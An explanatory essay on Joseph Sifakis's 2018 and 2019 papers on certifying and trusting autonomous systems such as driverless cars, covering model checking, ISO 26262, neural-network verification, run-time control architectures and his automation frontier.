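# Joseph Sifakis on trusting autonomous systems: two papers of 2018 and 2019 and what followed

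## What could be certified in 2018, and why self-driving cars did not fit

Joseph Sifakis is a Greek-French computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, computing's top prize, for model checking, a way of proving by computer that a design has a property its makers want. Late in his career he turned to autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, which pursue several goals in a changing environment with little or no human intervention. In *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), he argued that nobody can certify such systems the way authorities certify aircraft, and proposed a different way of designing them. In "Can We Trust Autonomous Systems? Boundaries and Risks" (2019), he asked which tasks people should hand to them at all. Both papers start from the fact that engineers at the time could prove a good deal about small, closed systems but very little about a car in traffic.

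Sifakis trained as an electrical engineer in Athens, went to Grenoble in 1970 to study theoretical physics and switched to computing within the year. He told Calude (2019), in *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis*, that the jury for his 1979 state doctorate liked the mathematics of model checking but doubted it would ever be useful. He found a use for it in communication protocols, and in 1993 he founded Verimag, a joint laboratory of Grenoble's institute of applied mathematics and the software firm Verilog. Its industrial partners, among them the companies that became Airbus and Schneider Electric, wanted guarantees for software that would fly aircraft or run in nuclear plants. By the mid-1990s he had decided that verification was "somehow hopeless" as the only basis for building complex systems. He left the field he had helped to found and turned to design, the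 whole path from requirements to working hardware and software. In Verimag's *Publications since 1995*, papers on verifying timed systems, whose correctness depends on when things happen, give way after 2000 to papers on assembling systems from components so that they are correct by construction.

### Model checking, and how it differs from testing

Before model checking, verifying a program meant writing a proof by hand, and a short program could need a long proof. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Sifakis independently in France, replaced the proof with a search. They explain in *Turing Lecture* that the engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with transitions between them and writes the desired property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about change over time. A program then searches the states to determine whether the property holds.

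A lift makes a convenient example, and Sifakis uses one himself: the door is always closed when the cabin moves. Suppose the lift serves two floors. Three facts describe its state: the floor where it stands (or which it last left), whether the cabin is moving, and whether the door is open. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conceivable states. In temporal logic the property reads

AG(moving → door shut)

which means that along all possible futures (A), at every moment (G), a moving cabin has a shut door. The controller obeys two rules: the motor starts only if the door is shut, and the door opens only if the cabin is standing still. The checker begins with the lift at floor 1, still and shut, and adds every state that one transition can reach, then every state reachable from those. The collection grows from one state to three, then four, then six, and then stops growing. Mathematicians call this a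 fixed point, and with finitely many states the search must arrive at one. The two states missing from the collection are the ones in which the cabin moves with its door open, so the property holds.

If the rule about the door is removed, the checker finds a forbidden state within two steps and prints the route to it, in which the motor starts and then the door opens between floors. Clarke thought it impossible to overstate the value of these counterexamples, and some engineers use model checking only to find them.

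The number of states grows exponentially as more such lifts are added. Six lifts running independently have 6⁶ = 46,656 joint states, and the first Grenoble tool could handle only about 20,000. Ten lifts have some 60 million. This "state explosion" drove most later research on the method. From 1987 on, more compact ways of representing sets of states made it possible to check systems with 10²⁰ states. Later refinements raised the figure past 10¹²⁰ for some designs, but no technique removes the problem in the worst case.

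Testing tries some of the things that can happen, using the real lift, a prototype or a simulation. A tester might ride the faulty lift a thousand times and miss the fault because nobody pressed the door button between floors. Verification covers every possible course of events in the model, but the result applies to the real lift only if the model is faithful, meaning that whatever is true of the model is also true of the lift. In his part of the Turing lecture, Sifakis said that engineers could generate exact models of hardware fairly easily. Software was harder, he said, because someone first had to define precisely what each construct of the programming language does, and nobody knew how to build equally detailed, faithful models of hardware and software together.

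For a driverless car, the model must also include the street. The 2018 paper reproduces a Californian research project's list of 28 things such a car must be able to do, including responding to citizens directing traffic after a crash. To verify that ability, an engineer would have to define a citizen directing traffic in terms of physical quantities, events and the geometry of the road. Sifakis thought this difficulty was insurmountable for the list as a whole. Verification is even harder if the car recognises people with a learned component, because the component's behaviour comes from training on data and there is no written requirement to check it against.

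### Critical and best-effort systems

Sifakis wants systems to be trustworthy, meaning that they behave as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and disturbances from their surroundings. Designers also want speed and low cost, which often conflict with trustworthiness. Engineers have settled the conflict by dividing systems into two classes. In a critical system, whose failure can kill or cause grave damage, trustworthiness comes first, and a certification authority enforces strict development standards. Designers of best-effort systems put performance and cost first, and the owners accept occasional failures as long as the service is available most of the time.

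Sifakis quantifies the gap between them. The second column of the table gives his failure rates, and the other two columns are calculated from those rates.

| System | Failures per hour | One failure in about | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years | 3 billion hours |
| Rocket | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 3 million hours |
| Best-effort system | 10⁻⁴ | 14 months | 30,000 hours |

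He cites no source for the rates, which are best taken as orders of magnitude. His rate for aircraft must refer to catastrophic failures, since individual parts break far more often. A rate per hour is also an odd measure for rockets, since they burn for only minutes.

The last column shows why testing alone cannot confirm that the most critical systems meet their required failure rates. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, it gets through T hours without failing with probability e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need about 3/λ hours without a single failure. For a best-effort system, thirty machines can complete those hours in six weeks. To confirm the aircraft figure, ten thousand machines would have to run day and night for 34 years, and a change to the software partway through would put the earlier hours in doubt. Sifakis likewise thinks that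 gathering enough evidence about cars from testing alone would take exorbitant time and money. In practice, the rest of the evidence has to come from analysing models and controlling how people build the system.

Critical design is also expensive. Sifakis cites empirical laws by which multiplying a system's reliability by some factor may raise its development cost exponentially, and enlarging the system at the same reliability has a similar effect. He concludes that critical design is practical only for small systems, of perhaps some hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A driverless car therefore does not fit the old division between critical and best-effort systems. It is critical because its failures can kill people, but its size and its dependence on learned software and remote data put it among the systems that engineers had only ever built on a best-effort basis.

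### What the standards require

The relevant standard for cars is ISO 26262, which Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, described as the first comprehensive standard for the electronics and software that perform safety functions in a vehicle. Sifakis wrote while the 2011 edition was in force. A new edition replaced it in December 2018, and its opening part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), sets out the approach. A manufacturer considers the hazards that malfunctioning electronics could cause and assigns an Automotive Safety Integrity Level according to the risk. That level determines which of the standard's requirements apply. The requirements cover the vehicle's whole life, from development to decommissioning. ISO confirmed the standard's software part in November 2024, so the scheme is still current.

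Development under ISO 26262 follows the "V-model". Engineers work down the left arm of the V by breaking the requirements for the whole system into requirements for its parts, then up the right arm by building the parts, joining them and testing the result at each stage. Sifakis believed in this model until he worked on industrial projects, where he found that engineers seldom know all the requirements at the start and almost never build a complex system from scratch. Designers of aircraft and rockets keep the same basic architecture for decades and modify it in small steps, because they already know it works.

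DO-178B is the aviation counterpart to the ISO standard and covers onboard software. (A later version, DO-178C, already existed when Sifakis wrote.) Sifakis concedes that neither standard can guarantee software without bugs. An authority that applies them can check the quality of the development process and get model-based assurance that the system will cope with predictable mishaps. Engineers can list most of what may go wrong with a flight controller and provide for each case in advance, but they cannot do the same for a car on the streets. The ISO standard is also limited to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, so it does not clearly cover a camera system that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow while every part works as built.

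This kind of certification applies to a finished product. The maker must fully establish at design time that the product is trustworthy, and nobody may change the design afterwards, including the chips. According to Sifakis, aircraft makers buy and store enough microprocessors at the outset for an estimated 50 years of production. They do this because a flight controller must respond within a fixed time, and the longest time its software can take depends on the processor, including how it organises its memory and whether it starts on instructions before it is clear that they will be needed. If the chip changes, even to a faster one, the old timing analysis no longer applies. A car company that sends its customers new software every month is therefore working outside this kind of certification.

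### Driverless cars and the Internet of Things

How much of this applies to a car depends on how much of the driving it does. Sifakis summarises the six levels defined by SAE, the engineering body whose scale the industry uses. At Level 0 the human does everything. At Level 1 the car provides assistance such as cruise control, but the driver keeps full control. At Level 2 the car handles both speed and steering under certain conditions, such as on a motorway. At Level 3 the car also monitors the road, but the driver must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the car drives itself within limited areas or in special circumstances such as traffic jams. At Level 5 the car needs no human anywhere.

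Sifakis doubted that the scale describes a steady progression. He singled out Level 3, where a passive driver suddenly has to act. A year later he told Calude that the industry should skip this level, because a driver who is reading a newspaper when the request comes may have no time to respond. Full automation might even be simpler to engineer, because it removes the handover.

Self-driving cars were one case of a larger ambition, the Internet of Things, which aims to connect devices of all kinds, from thermostats to power stations, through a common network. Sifakis divides it into two parts, the second much harder than the first. The "Human" Internet of Things improves on the existing internet by giving more intelligent answers to people's requests. In the "Industrial" Internet of Things, machines act on one another in fast closed loops, and people intervene only to change a setting or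 prevent a danger. He places transport systems, electricity grids and financial services in this second part. Delays can be more dangerous there than in a search engine, because a late message between two vehicles may cause a collision.

In 2018 Sifakis thought the industrial part was out of reach. Engineers had built the internet's infrastructure piecemeal, so nobody could guarantee its safety or security, and most of its protocols could not guarantee a response within a short, fixed time. Faults could also spread to a carefully designed critical system from the large, loosely built systems connected to it. He saw almost no progress on these problems over the preceding decades.

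### Three attitudes of 2018

Companies were pressing ahead regardless, and Sifakis attributed this partly to a change of opinion. People in computing had once hoped their field would become as predictable as civil engineering. He saw three attitudes that had replaced that hope, and he wrote the paper to argue against all of them.

One was resignation, the view that automation brings such large benefits that society should accept the risks. Sifakis cites Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, who had compared cyber security to public health, but Cerf is a poor example. *Take Two Aspirin and Call Me in the Morning* is about malware. In it Cerf wonders whether to quarantine infected computers and whether machine learning could spot unusual traffic, and he asks for "much better tools", but he never weighs the benefits of automation against its dangers. Warren Buffett, whom Sifakis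 also quotes, is a better example. Talking about cyber insurance, Buffett put the risk of a $400 billion disaster at about 2%. An insurer can price that risk and carry on, but Sifakis objects to engineers taking the same attitude.

Others trusted that things would improve without much change in how people design systems. Here Sifakis accurately quotes Elon Musk. The Next Web (2016) reported Musk's remark that June that autonomous driving was "a basically solved problem" and less than two years away, with legislation as the remaining obstacle. Sifakis was still checking his references on 3 June 2018, two years and a day after the report, and consumers could not yet buy a fully autonomous car. He objects that artificial intelligence, though essential to autonomy, does not help anyone make the design of the whole system free of flaws, and this objection does not depend on the missed date.

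The remaining attitude was to dismiss theory and proceed by trial and error, as Sifakis thought the builders of large web systems did. As evidence he cites a 2014 article by Ivar Jacobson and Ed Seidewitz in Communications of the ACM, *A New Software Engineering*, which notes that practitioners have "largely shunned" formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include model checking. But the article also calls for a theory of software engineering. Jacobson and Seidewitz point out that craftsmen built cathedrals, some of which fell down, and that skyscrapers had to wait for a theory of structures. They want to derive the theory from what good programmers already do, whereas Sifakis would look to mathematics and architecture.

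Sifakis agrees with the practitioners more than his tone suggests. In the same paper he writes that formal methods failed to make computing a mature engineering discipline, that there are good reasons to think computing has no theory as tidy as that of physical engineering, and that the most brilliant researchers prefer elegant frameworks unconnected to practice. But he does not accept this as a reason to put systems that can kill people into use without a rigorous account of why anyone should trust them.

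## The 2018 paper: correctness that cannot be settled before deployment

In the 2018 paper, Sifakis defines autonomy as three abilities: choosing among possible goals, planning how to reach them, and adapting, for instance by learning. A driverless car might choose to overtake a cyclist, plan the manoeuvre, and leave more room next time.

He describes the degree of autonomy as the product of three independent factors:

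autonomy = complexity of environment × complexity of mission × absence of human intervention

Sifakis gives no units for the three factors, so nobody can calculate a car's autonomy from the formula. But because he multiplies the factors rather than adding them, a system needs all three to be autonomous. A lift runs all day without an operator, but it has very little autonomy because its surroundings and task are so simple. A bomb-disposal robot does a difficult job in a difficult place, but if an operator steers every movement, the third factor is zero and so is the product.

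The formula also ranks two systems when one is ahead on some factor and behind on none, but it gives no reliable ranking when each is ahead on a different factor. Suppose one machine scores 2 for environment and 3 for mission, a second scores 4 and 1, and neither needs a human. The first leads by 6 to 4. But if only the order of the scores is meaningful, the second machine's environment could just as well be scored 10, and then the second leads by 10 to 6. It is also doubtful that the factors are independent, since a Level 4 car can do without a driver because its makers have restricted its environment.

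The factors are more useful for dividing up the design problem. For harder environments, Sifakis wants better ways to build components that closely combine software and machinery. For harder missions, he wants architectures that can reorganise themselves, as when vehicles join and leave a convoy. The third factor is the removal of the people who used to deal with uncertain situations. He proposes replacing them with adaptive control because he thinks verification before deployment cannot deal with those situations.

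### Where verification runs out

Model checkers search a model of the whole system at once. Sifakis says that, despite intensive research, nobody had found an automatic way to infer a system's properties from those of its parts with a reasonable amount of computation. With such a method, an engineer could check six lifts with six states each by going through 36 states instead of 46,656 joint states. This is difficult because many important properties concern how the parts interact. Two cars can each signal correctly and keep a safe distance from the car in front, and still move into the same gap at the same moment.

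The model must also include whatever might go wrong. With twenty kinds of mishap, each of which may or may not be present, there are already about a million combinations, before anyone considers their order or timing. According to Sifakis, the number of potentially critical events explodes as systems become more complex and more open. Security is harder still, because the engineer has to foresee what an ingenious attacker will try. (He defines a faithful model the wrong way round here, as one that has every property of the real system.)

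Analysis can fail even on a question about the computer alone, such as the longest time a program may take. Engineers simplify the processor into a model, then simplify again to make the calculation feasible, each time in ways that can only overestimate the time. On a sophisticated chip, the result may be too far above the true time to be useful. On chips with several cores, the problem is also circular, because engineers need the worst-case times to decide which task runs on which core, but those times depend on that decision, since the tasks compete for shared resources. Sifakis notes that the flight-control software of most Airbus types avoids this problem because it is simple and runs directly on the hardware.

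His next objection is that requirements are hard to translate into properties that a program can check, as with the citizen directing traffic after a crash. The problem arises in any open system, one that deals with people and machines its designers do not control.

### Yielding to a pedestrian

Item 26 on the list of 28 driving competencies is to yield to pedestrians and cyclists at intersections and crosswalks. Sifakis does not break down any of the items, so the following breakdown is only an illustration.

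Braking is the easy part. If a car travels at speed v, its brakes respond after a time t and they slow it at a rate a, it needs a distance of

d_stop = vt + v²/2a

to come to a halt. At 50 km/h, with a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², that is 7 + 16 = 23 metres. If d is the distance to the crossing, an engineer can write

AG(person crossing ∧ d ≥ d_stop → car stops before the line)

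which means that whenever a person is crossing and the car still has room to stop, it stops. But if someone steps out when the car is 15 metres away, the condition on the left is false, and the formula lets the car drive on. The engineer can add a limit on the approach speed: to stop within 15 metres the car must be doing less than about 39 km/h. This is still arithmetic. The difficulty is deciding when the limit applies. If it applies whenever anybody is near the kerb, the car will crawl through every shopping street. If it applies only when somebody is about to cross, the engineer needs a definition of being about to cross.

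Researchers have since put a fair number of traffic rules into temporal logic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, called the rules "fuzzy and not well defined" but formalised a set for dual carriageways. One formula in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) covers the British rule about giving way to people who have started to cross at a junction. It requires the car to give way if it is watching a road user and that road user is crossing. The formula takes "is crossing" as given, so another part of the car has to work out from camera images whether it is true. Other rules resist translation altogether. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, cite the instruction that drivers who have overtaken should return to the left promptly but must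 not "cut in", and point out that learner drivers spend much of their training on such special cases.

The formula also needs a definition of a person. It should include somebody pushing a bicycle, a wheelchair user, a child in a dinosaur costume and a man who has fallen over, but not a photograph of a man on the side of a bus. A year before Sifakis, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) asked, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A partial specification is possible. For example, if no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, the car can discard any "pedestrian" that is taller. But engineers turned to machine learning for perception because they could not write a complete specification. Training examples do not replace one, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), because a training set is always incomplete and may not be representative.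 *PCICF* (2025), a paper on pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from ISO 21448, a later safety standard that emphasises unknown hazards. In the example, a detector ignores a skateboard because it moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data.

### Can anyone verify a learned component?

Sifakis says without qualification that machine learning techniques "cannot be verified", for the "simple and obvious reason" that nobody develops them from requirements, such as one specifying how a dog looks different from a cat. This was too sweeping even in 2018. In 2017, researchers had written ten properties for a family of small neural networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, and had proved some of them. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and outputs a turn advisory, so people could state in advance what the advice should be, even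 though the networks had learned it from data.

Verifiers for neural networks have improved a great deal since 2018. A typical problem starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and allows every pixel to vary slightly. The verifier calculates upper and lower bounds on each layer's outputs across all those variations. If the bounds show that the correct class always scores highest, this proves that the network classifies every variation correctly. If the bounds are too loose to tell, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

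Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report what the best tools can do. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest had 138 million. These are some of the problems:

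| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight remains stable within a given region |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Ten written rules about the advice |
| Small image classifiers (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
| Generator of road images joined to a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | The estimate stays close to the distance requested from the generator |
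| Large image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 |

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the same range of sizes, though the number of competing tools rose from seven to thirteen. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a proof about one altered pixel in a huge network may be easier than a proof about every pixel in a small one. Robustness verification is NP-hard in general, as Sidibomma (2026) notes in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, so no known method is fast in every case, and the quicker methods usually give looser bounds. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports that two leading tools ran out of memory on networks that label every pixel of an image, and offers probabilistic guarantees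 instead.

Sifakis's cats and dogs are among the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One network that Ladner and colleagues describe labels 83.5% of the test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of them, a verifier also proved that the label stays the same under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel. Such a proof shows that the network will still label a particular photograph a dog if its pixels change slightly. A person had to identify the dog in the first place, and the proof does not cover other photographs of dogs. Such proofs may cover only tiny changes. One set of problems in the competition concerns camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre.

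Some researchers use a second learned network to supply the missing requirement. It generates images of the relevant variations, such as a vehicle at different distances, and the verifier checks the first network against all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the specification is then only as good as the generator's model of the real world, and that people should check what it produces. Sifakis was therefore wrong that learned components cannot be verified, but he was right about the property a driverless car most needs, because no verifier can prove that a network recognises pedestrians until somebody can state what that means.

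### Cheaper proofs

The runner-up in the 2026 competition was a tool that an AI coding agent wrote for two researchers over two months. AI is also making proofs much easier to produce. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. As *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, a language model can propose any number of them and a conventional checker will reject the bad ones, so nobody has to trust the model.

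Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used this method to produce verified security software. AI agents wrote nearly all the code, and a prover confirmed 49,280 conditions across about 78,000 lines. Philipp estimates that this reduced human supervision by a factor of 20 to 40, but the estimate comes from a single comparison with a junior developer. For most of the protocols, the proofs ruled out only run-time errors such as overflows. In one of these protocols, an agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. The code passed every proof because nobody had specified the order of the fields as a property to prove. When the software connected to an independent program, the connection opened normally but the first encrypted message failed.

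Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, tested how much formal specifications help an AI model solve 500 real software problems. The model solved 95% of them when given a correct specification, up from 85%. It gained nothing when it had to write its own specifications, and only 56% of those passed an audit. Most of the bad ones covered only part of the required behaviour.

These results weaken Sifakis's argument that critical design is too expensive for large systems. Cheaper proofs could extend critical design to much more of a car's software, wherever someone can write down what the software should do. Stronger models will probably also write better specifications when a standard or a set of tests shows what was intended. A careful reader could have caught the swapped fields because they violated a published standard. No published standard completely defines a pedestrian, so cheaper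 proofs don't solve the problem of specifying one.

### Control in place of proof

Designers of critical systems plan for the worst case, which often makes the systems larger and more expensive than necessary. They leave whatever the systems cannot handle to human operators. A driverless car has no operator, and nobody can list all its hazards in advance, so Sifakis gives up on guaranteeing trustworthiness at design time. He proposes instead that a controller monitor the running system and steer it away from harm when something goes wrong.

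He divides the controller's work into three functions. Objective management chooses the best objective for the current state by weighing several criteria in a predictive model of the system. Planning determines how to achieve it. Learning updates the model's parameters from observations. In the crosswalk example, suppose it starts to rain. The learning function detects that the brakes now slow the car at only 3 m/s², which raises the stopping distance at 50 km/h from 23 metres to 39. The objective manager changes the objective from keeping to the speed limit to being able to stop, and the planner calculates how to slow down. Sifakis had already used the method in systems that mix critical and best-effort services, where the controller reserves enough resources for the critical ones and shares out the rest as well as it can.

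Knowledge-based design builds this controller into the architecture from the start. At each step, the designers record which essential properties they have established, so that in the end they know which ones hold before deployment and which ones the system must monitor and enforce while it runs. Sifakis arranges the result in three layers:

- The top layer stores knowledge, both what the designers proved and what the system has found out in operation.
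- The middle layer contains the predictive model and uses the stored knowledge to manage objectives and resources.
- The bottom layer carries out basic operations, and its designers must establish before deployment that it works correctly. In a car it might include the brake controller.

Sifakis counts a system as correct if the two kinds of knowledge together let someone infer that it meets its requirements. But he ranks knowledge by how well people can justify it. Mathematical theorems come first, then scientific laws, then empirical knowledge, which includes most of what machines learn. An inference that uses all of these is no more certain than its weakest premise. By this ranking, a car whose top layer relies on a learned detector has only empirical support for its correctness, even if its designers have proved a lot about the brakes.

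### Detecting danger in time

The architecture allows a weaker definition of correctness. Ideally, designers would prove that every state the system can reach is trustworthy. Sifakis accepts that in practice some will not be, and divides these into fatal and non-fatal states. In a fatal state, the system's trustworthiness is definitely lost, whether or not anyone has died. In a non-fatal state, the system can detect the problem early enough to isolate it and return to a trustworthy state. A system is correct if it never enters a fatal state and can always recover in time from non-fatal ones. In *Autonomous Systems* (November 2018), he described this as a move from correctness at design time to "autonomic correctness".

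The definition assumes that the car detects the hazard. Suppose a person steps onto the crossing when the car is 30 metres away on a dry road at 50 km/h. The car needs 23 metres to stop, which leaves 7 metres, or half a second, to detect the person. If the detector takes longer, a recoverable state becomes fatal. If it never recognises people on skateboards, the state is fatal from the start for anyone riding one. Whether a state is recoverable or fatal therefore depends on the detector as well as the brakes, and designers cannot classify it without knowing how good the detector is.

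Sifakis does not say what would guarantee this. He hopes for "enhanced predictability" and advises that a crude, fast response is often better than a refined, slow one. That advice helps only after the car has noticed something. Moving the check from design time to run time still leaves the need for a definition. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that monitoring a running system requires a specification, just as verification and testing do. For example, a monitor that checks whether the car is yielding to pedestrians needs a definition of a pedestrian.

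One possible answer is redundancy. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests running several pedestrian recognisers with different designs and training sets, and treating disagreement as a warning. If two recognisers each miss one person in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same person only one time in a million. But if one also misses a tenth of the people the other misses, perhaps because neither training set contained skateboarders, both will miss one person in ten thousand.

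A better answer is to make the check simpler than the component it guards. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) recommends limiting the influence of components that are hard to verify, such as neural networks, and rigorously checking their outputs. In a car, a separate system could use radar to brake for any solid object within stopping distance, however the cameras classify it. Engineers can state that rule using only distance and speed, and it protects both the skateboarder and the child in the dinosaur costume. They would still have to show that the radar detects such objects reliably, and the car would sometimes stop for rubbish. The rule also doesn't cover a person who is still on the pavement but about to step out. In that case the car depends on its learned component, and engineers can only estimate its error rate from trials.

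## The 2019 paper: which tasks to entrust to a machine

When engineers can only estimate how often a system fails, somebody has to decide which tasks it may do anyway. Sifakis discussed that decision in "Can We Trust Autonomous Systems? Boundaries and Risks", an invited paper for the verification conference ATVA. Springer published it in October 2019 in the proceedings, Chen, Cheng and Esparza's *Automated Technology for Verification and Analysis* (2019). He had given a lecture with the same title that September at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where prizewinners in mathematics and computing meet young researchers. His ATVA talk was apparently called "In Search of a Foundation for Next Generation Autonomous Systems". ATVA 2019's *Program for Monday, October 28th* (2019) lists that talk without naming a speaker, but the abstract repeats phrases from slides he had shown in Milan in July. The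 arguments below come from the Heidelberg lecture, its abstract and the Milan slides, and he may have put them differently in the printed paper.

### Ranking knowledge

The 2018 paper ranked mathematical knowledge above scientific, and scientific above empirical, by how well people can justify it. In the abstract of the lecture, Sifakis, in *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*, adds generality as a second criterion. The recording, Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*, shows how he combined the two in a pyramid. At the bottom he adds single facts, such as today's temperature, and whatever follows from combining them. Empirical knowledge generalises from many facts without explaining them, while scientific knowledge comes with a model that justifies it. (He puts "meta-knowledge" at the very top and does not explain it.)

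Each level has its own kind of evidence. Passing some tests gives "sufficient" evidence for an empirical claim, a scientific model gives "conclusive" evidence, and a mathematical proof is irrefutable. Sifakis compares two experiments to show the difference. In one, Galileo applies various forces to a mass, measures the accelerations and finds that they are proportional to the forces. The resulting formula, F = ma, covers forces he never tried, and anyone can examine it. In the other, a neural network learns from labelled pictures of cats and dogs. It can also classify new pictures, but it doesn't explain its predictions with a formula for the difference between a cat and a dog.

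This matters for trust because the standards for critical systems usually require conclusive evidence. Engineers can use the laws of physics to show that a bridge will stand for a century, but for a learned component they have only test results. Sifakis still sees a use for empirical knowledge. On the Milan slides, also titled *Autonomous Systems*, he notes that economies and epidemics depend on too many parameters for a complete theory, and that machine learning may help predict them.

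The ranking has weaknesses. In the lecture Sifakis defines conclusive evidence as evidence that no other experiment can falsify, but in 2018 he had called scientific knowledge falsifiable, which is the usual view. More importantly, a claim's rank is a poor guide to how often it is wrong. A calculation from an unfaithful model may fail more often than a well-tested rule of thumb. Medicine relies heavily on empirical evidence, and doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. The US Food and Drug Administration, which Sifakis lists among the institutions that guarantee trustworthiness, approves new drugs mainly on the results of clinical trials. But the agency examines the trials itself, and the maker cannot change the drug afterwards without permission. Empirical evidence can justify trust in a critical product if someone independent checks the evidence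 and the product stays the same, so Sifakis's complaint about driverless cars is strongest where neither condition holds.

### The automation frontier

To decide whether a system should do a task, Sifakis compares two quantities. Criticality belongs to the task, and expresses how severe the consequences are if it is done wrongly. Trustworthiness belongs to the system. He puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, "for the sake of simplicity", and plots one against the other. The diagonal is the automation frontier. A task is on the machine's side of it if

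trustworthiness of the system ≥ criticality of the task

and otherwise it stays with people.

The Milan slides place several tasks on the diagram. Targeted advertising is on the machine's side because a badly chosen advertisement does little harm. Train driving is also there, even though a crash can kill hundreds, because the decisions are simple enough for engineers to build a system reliable enough for the risk. Nursing stays with people because it requires good awareness of the situation and the ability to manage several goals at once. Sifakis puts car driving in an intermediate group with brain surgery and trading, where the problem is to choose how much of the work to give to the machine.

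Neither axis has a measured scale, so the diagonal cannot settle a disputed case. The 2018 paper gives failure rates of 10⁻⁹ per hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁶ for rockets and 10⁻⁴ for best-effort systems. If every tenfold improvement counts equally and aircraft score 1, rockets score 0.67 and best-effort systems 0.44. If the score is instead the share of hours without a failure, all three score at least 0.9999. A best-effort system could therefore be trusted with a task of criticality 0.6 on the second scale but not on the first. The diagonal is meaningful only after somebody has decided which failure rate each level of criticality requires, as standards do for some industries. Sifakis called the aircraft figure "the magic number" and told his audience not to ask him how anyone computes it.

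A reader of SciLogs' report on the lecture, *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics*, found another difficulty. The diagram puts the words "trusted human" where system trustworthiness is low, which is puzzling if the axis describes whoever does the task. The label makes sense if the axis describes only the machine, but then the diagram doesn't show how well people do. It assigns them every task for which no machine is good enough, even if they do it worse than a machine would.

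For tasks that people already do, such as driving, the human record is a better standard than the failure rate Sifakis gives for aircraft, at least to begin with. *Driving to Safety* (2016), which he cites, is by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND and uses a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some 300 times the aircraft rate. A car that killed half as many people as human drivers do would still exceed the aircraft rate by a factor of more than 150. If regulators held it to the aircraft standard, they would leave driving to people, and twice as many would die.

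Sifakis allows for two influences that shift the frontier. People accept an unreliable system if it performs well and little is at stake. When a lot is at stake, they demand more of a machine because they forgive human errors more readily, which he calls a bias.

For autonomous systems doing complex critical tasks, Sifakis adds the condition that they must work harmoniously with people, which he calls "symbiotic autonomy". This takes more than a good screen, because machines represent information in explicit detail, while a person needs a quick overall picture. He says this mismatch has contributed to well-known aircraft accidents. People need a safe way to overrule the machine at the right moment, and the machine needs a safe way to request help. For example, he describes a car that stops when it meets a situation it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who can look after many cars.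 This avoids the sudden handover to the driver at SAE Level 3. But the car must first be able to stop safely, and he points out that stopping halfway through overtaking on a two-way road is unwise.

### Five risks

Sifakis thought car makers were departing from established practice in several ways, and that the authorities were letting them. The table shows where he raised each concern.

| Risk | 2018 paper | 2019 lecture |
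|---|---|---|
| One learned network does all the driving ("end-to-end" design) | Not raised | Raised |
| Makers offer mileage as proof of safety | Only a general objection to relying on tests | Raised |
| Makers certify their own cars | Raised | Raised |
| Makers change critical software every month | Raised, with Tesla as the example | Raised |
| Regulators give way | Raised, under "market and business pressure" | US authorities called permissive, perhaps permanently |

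In an end-to-end design, a single network turns camera images into steering and acceleration. Nobody can check an intermediate step, such as whether the network noticed a cyclist. Sifakis gave Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, as his example, but the description fit its cars poorly because they also used radar, laser sensors and detailed maps, with separate software for perceiving the road and planning a route through it. He preferred a hybrid in which learned components recognise the situation and conventional, model-based software decides what to do. He admitted that this depends on the "strong assumption" that the learned components recognise every kind of situation that requires a different manoeuvre.

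Sifakis objects to monthly updates because they invalidate the evidence for the earlier version. That is true of an update that changes how the car drives, but leaving a known fault in place is also dangerous. Aviation is also less strict than he suggests. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing rewrote the flight-control software involved, and the US aviation authority approved the change in 2020. The authority had delegated much of the original certification to Boeing's own employees. Still, an aviation regulator must approve a safety-critical change before passengers fly with it, a requirement Sifakis found missing for cars.

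### Who certifies a car

Sifakis told the Heidelberg audience that public authorities let makers certify their own autonomous vehicles. In the 2018 paper, he contrasted this with toasters, which he said must go through an independent laboratory. The contrast is only partly accurate because the rules differ between jurisdictions.

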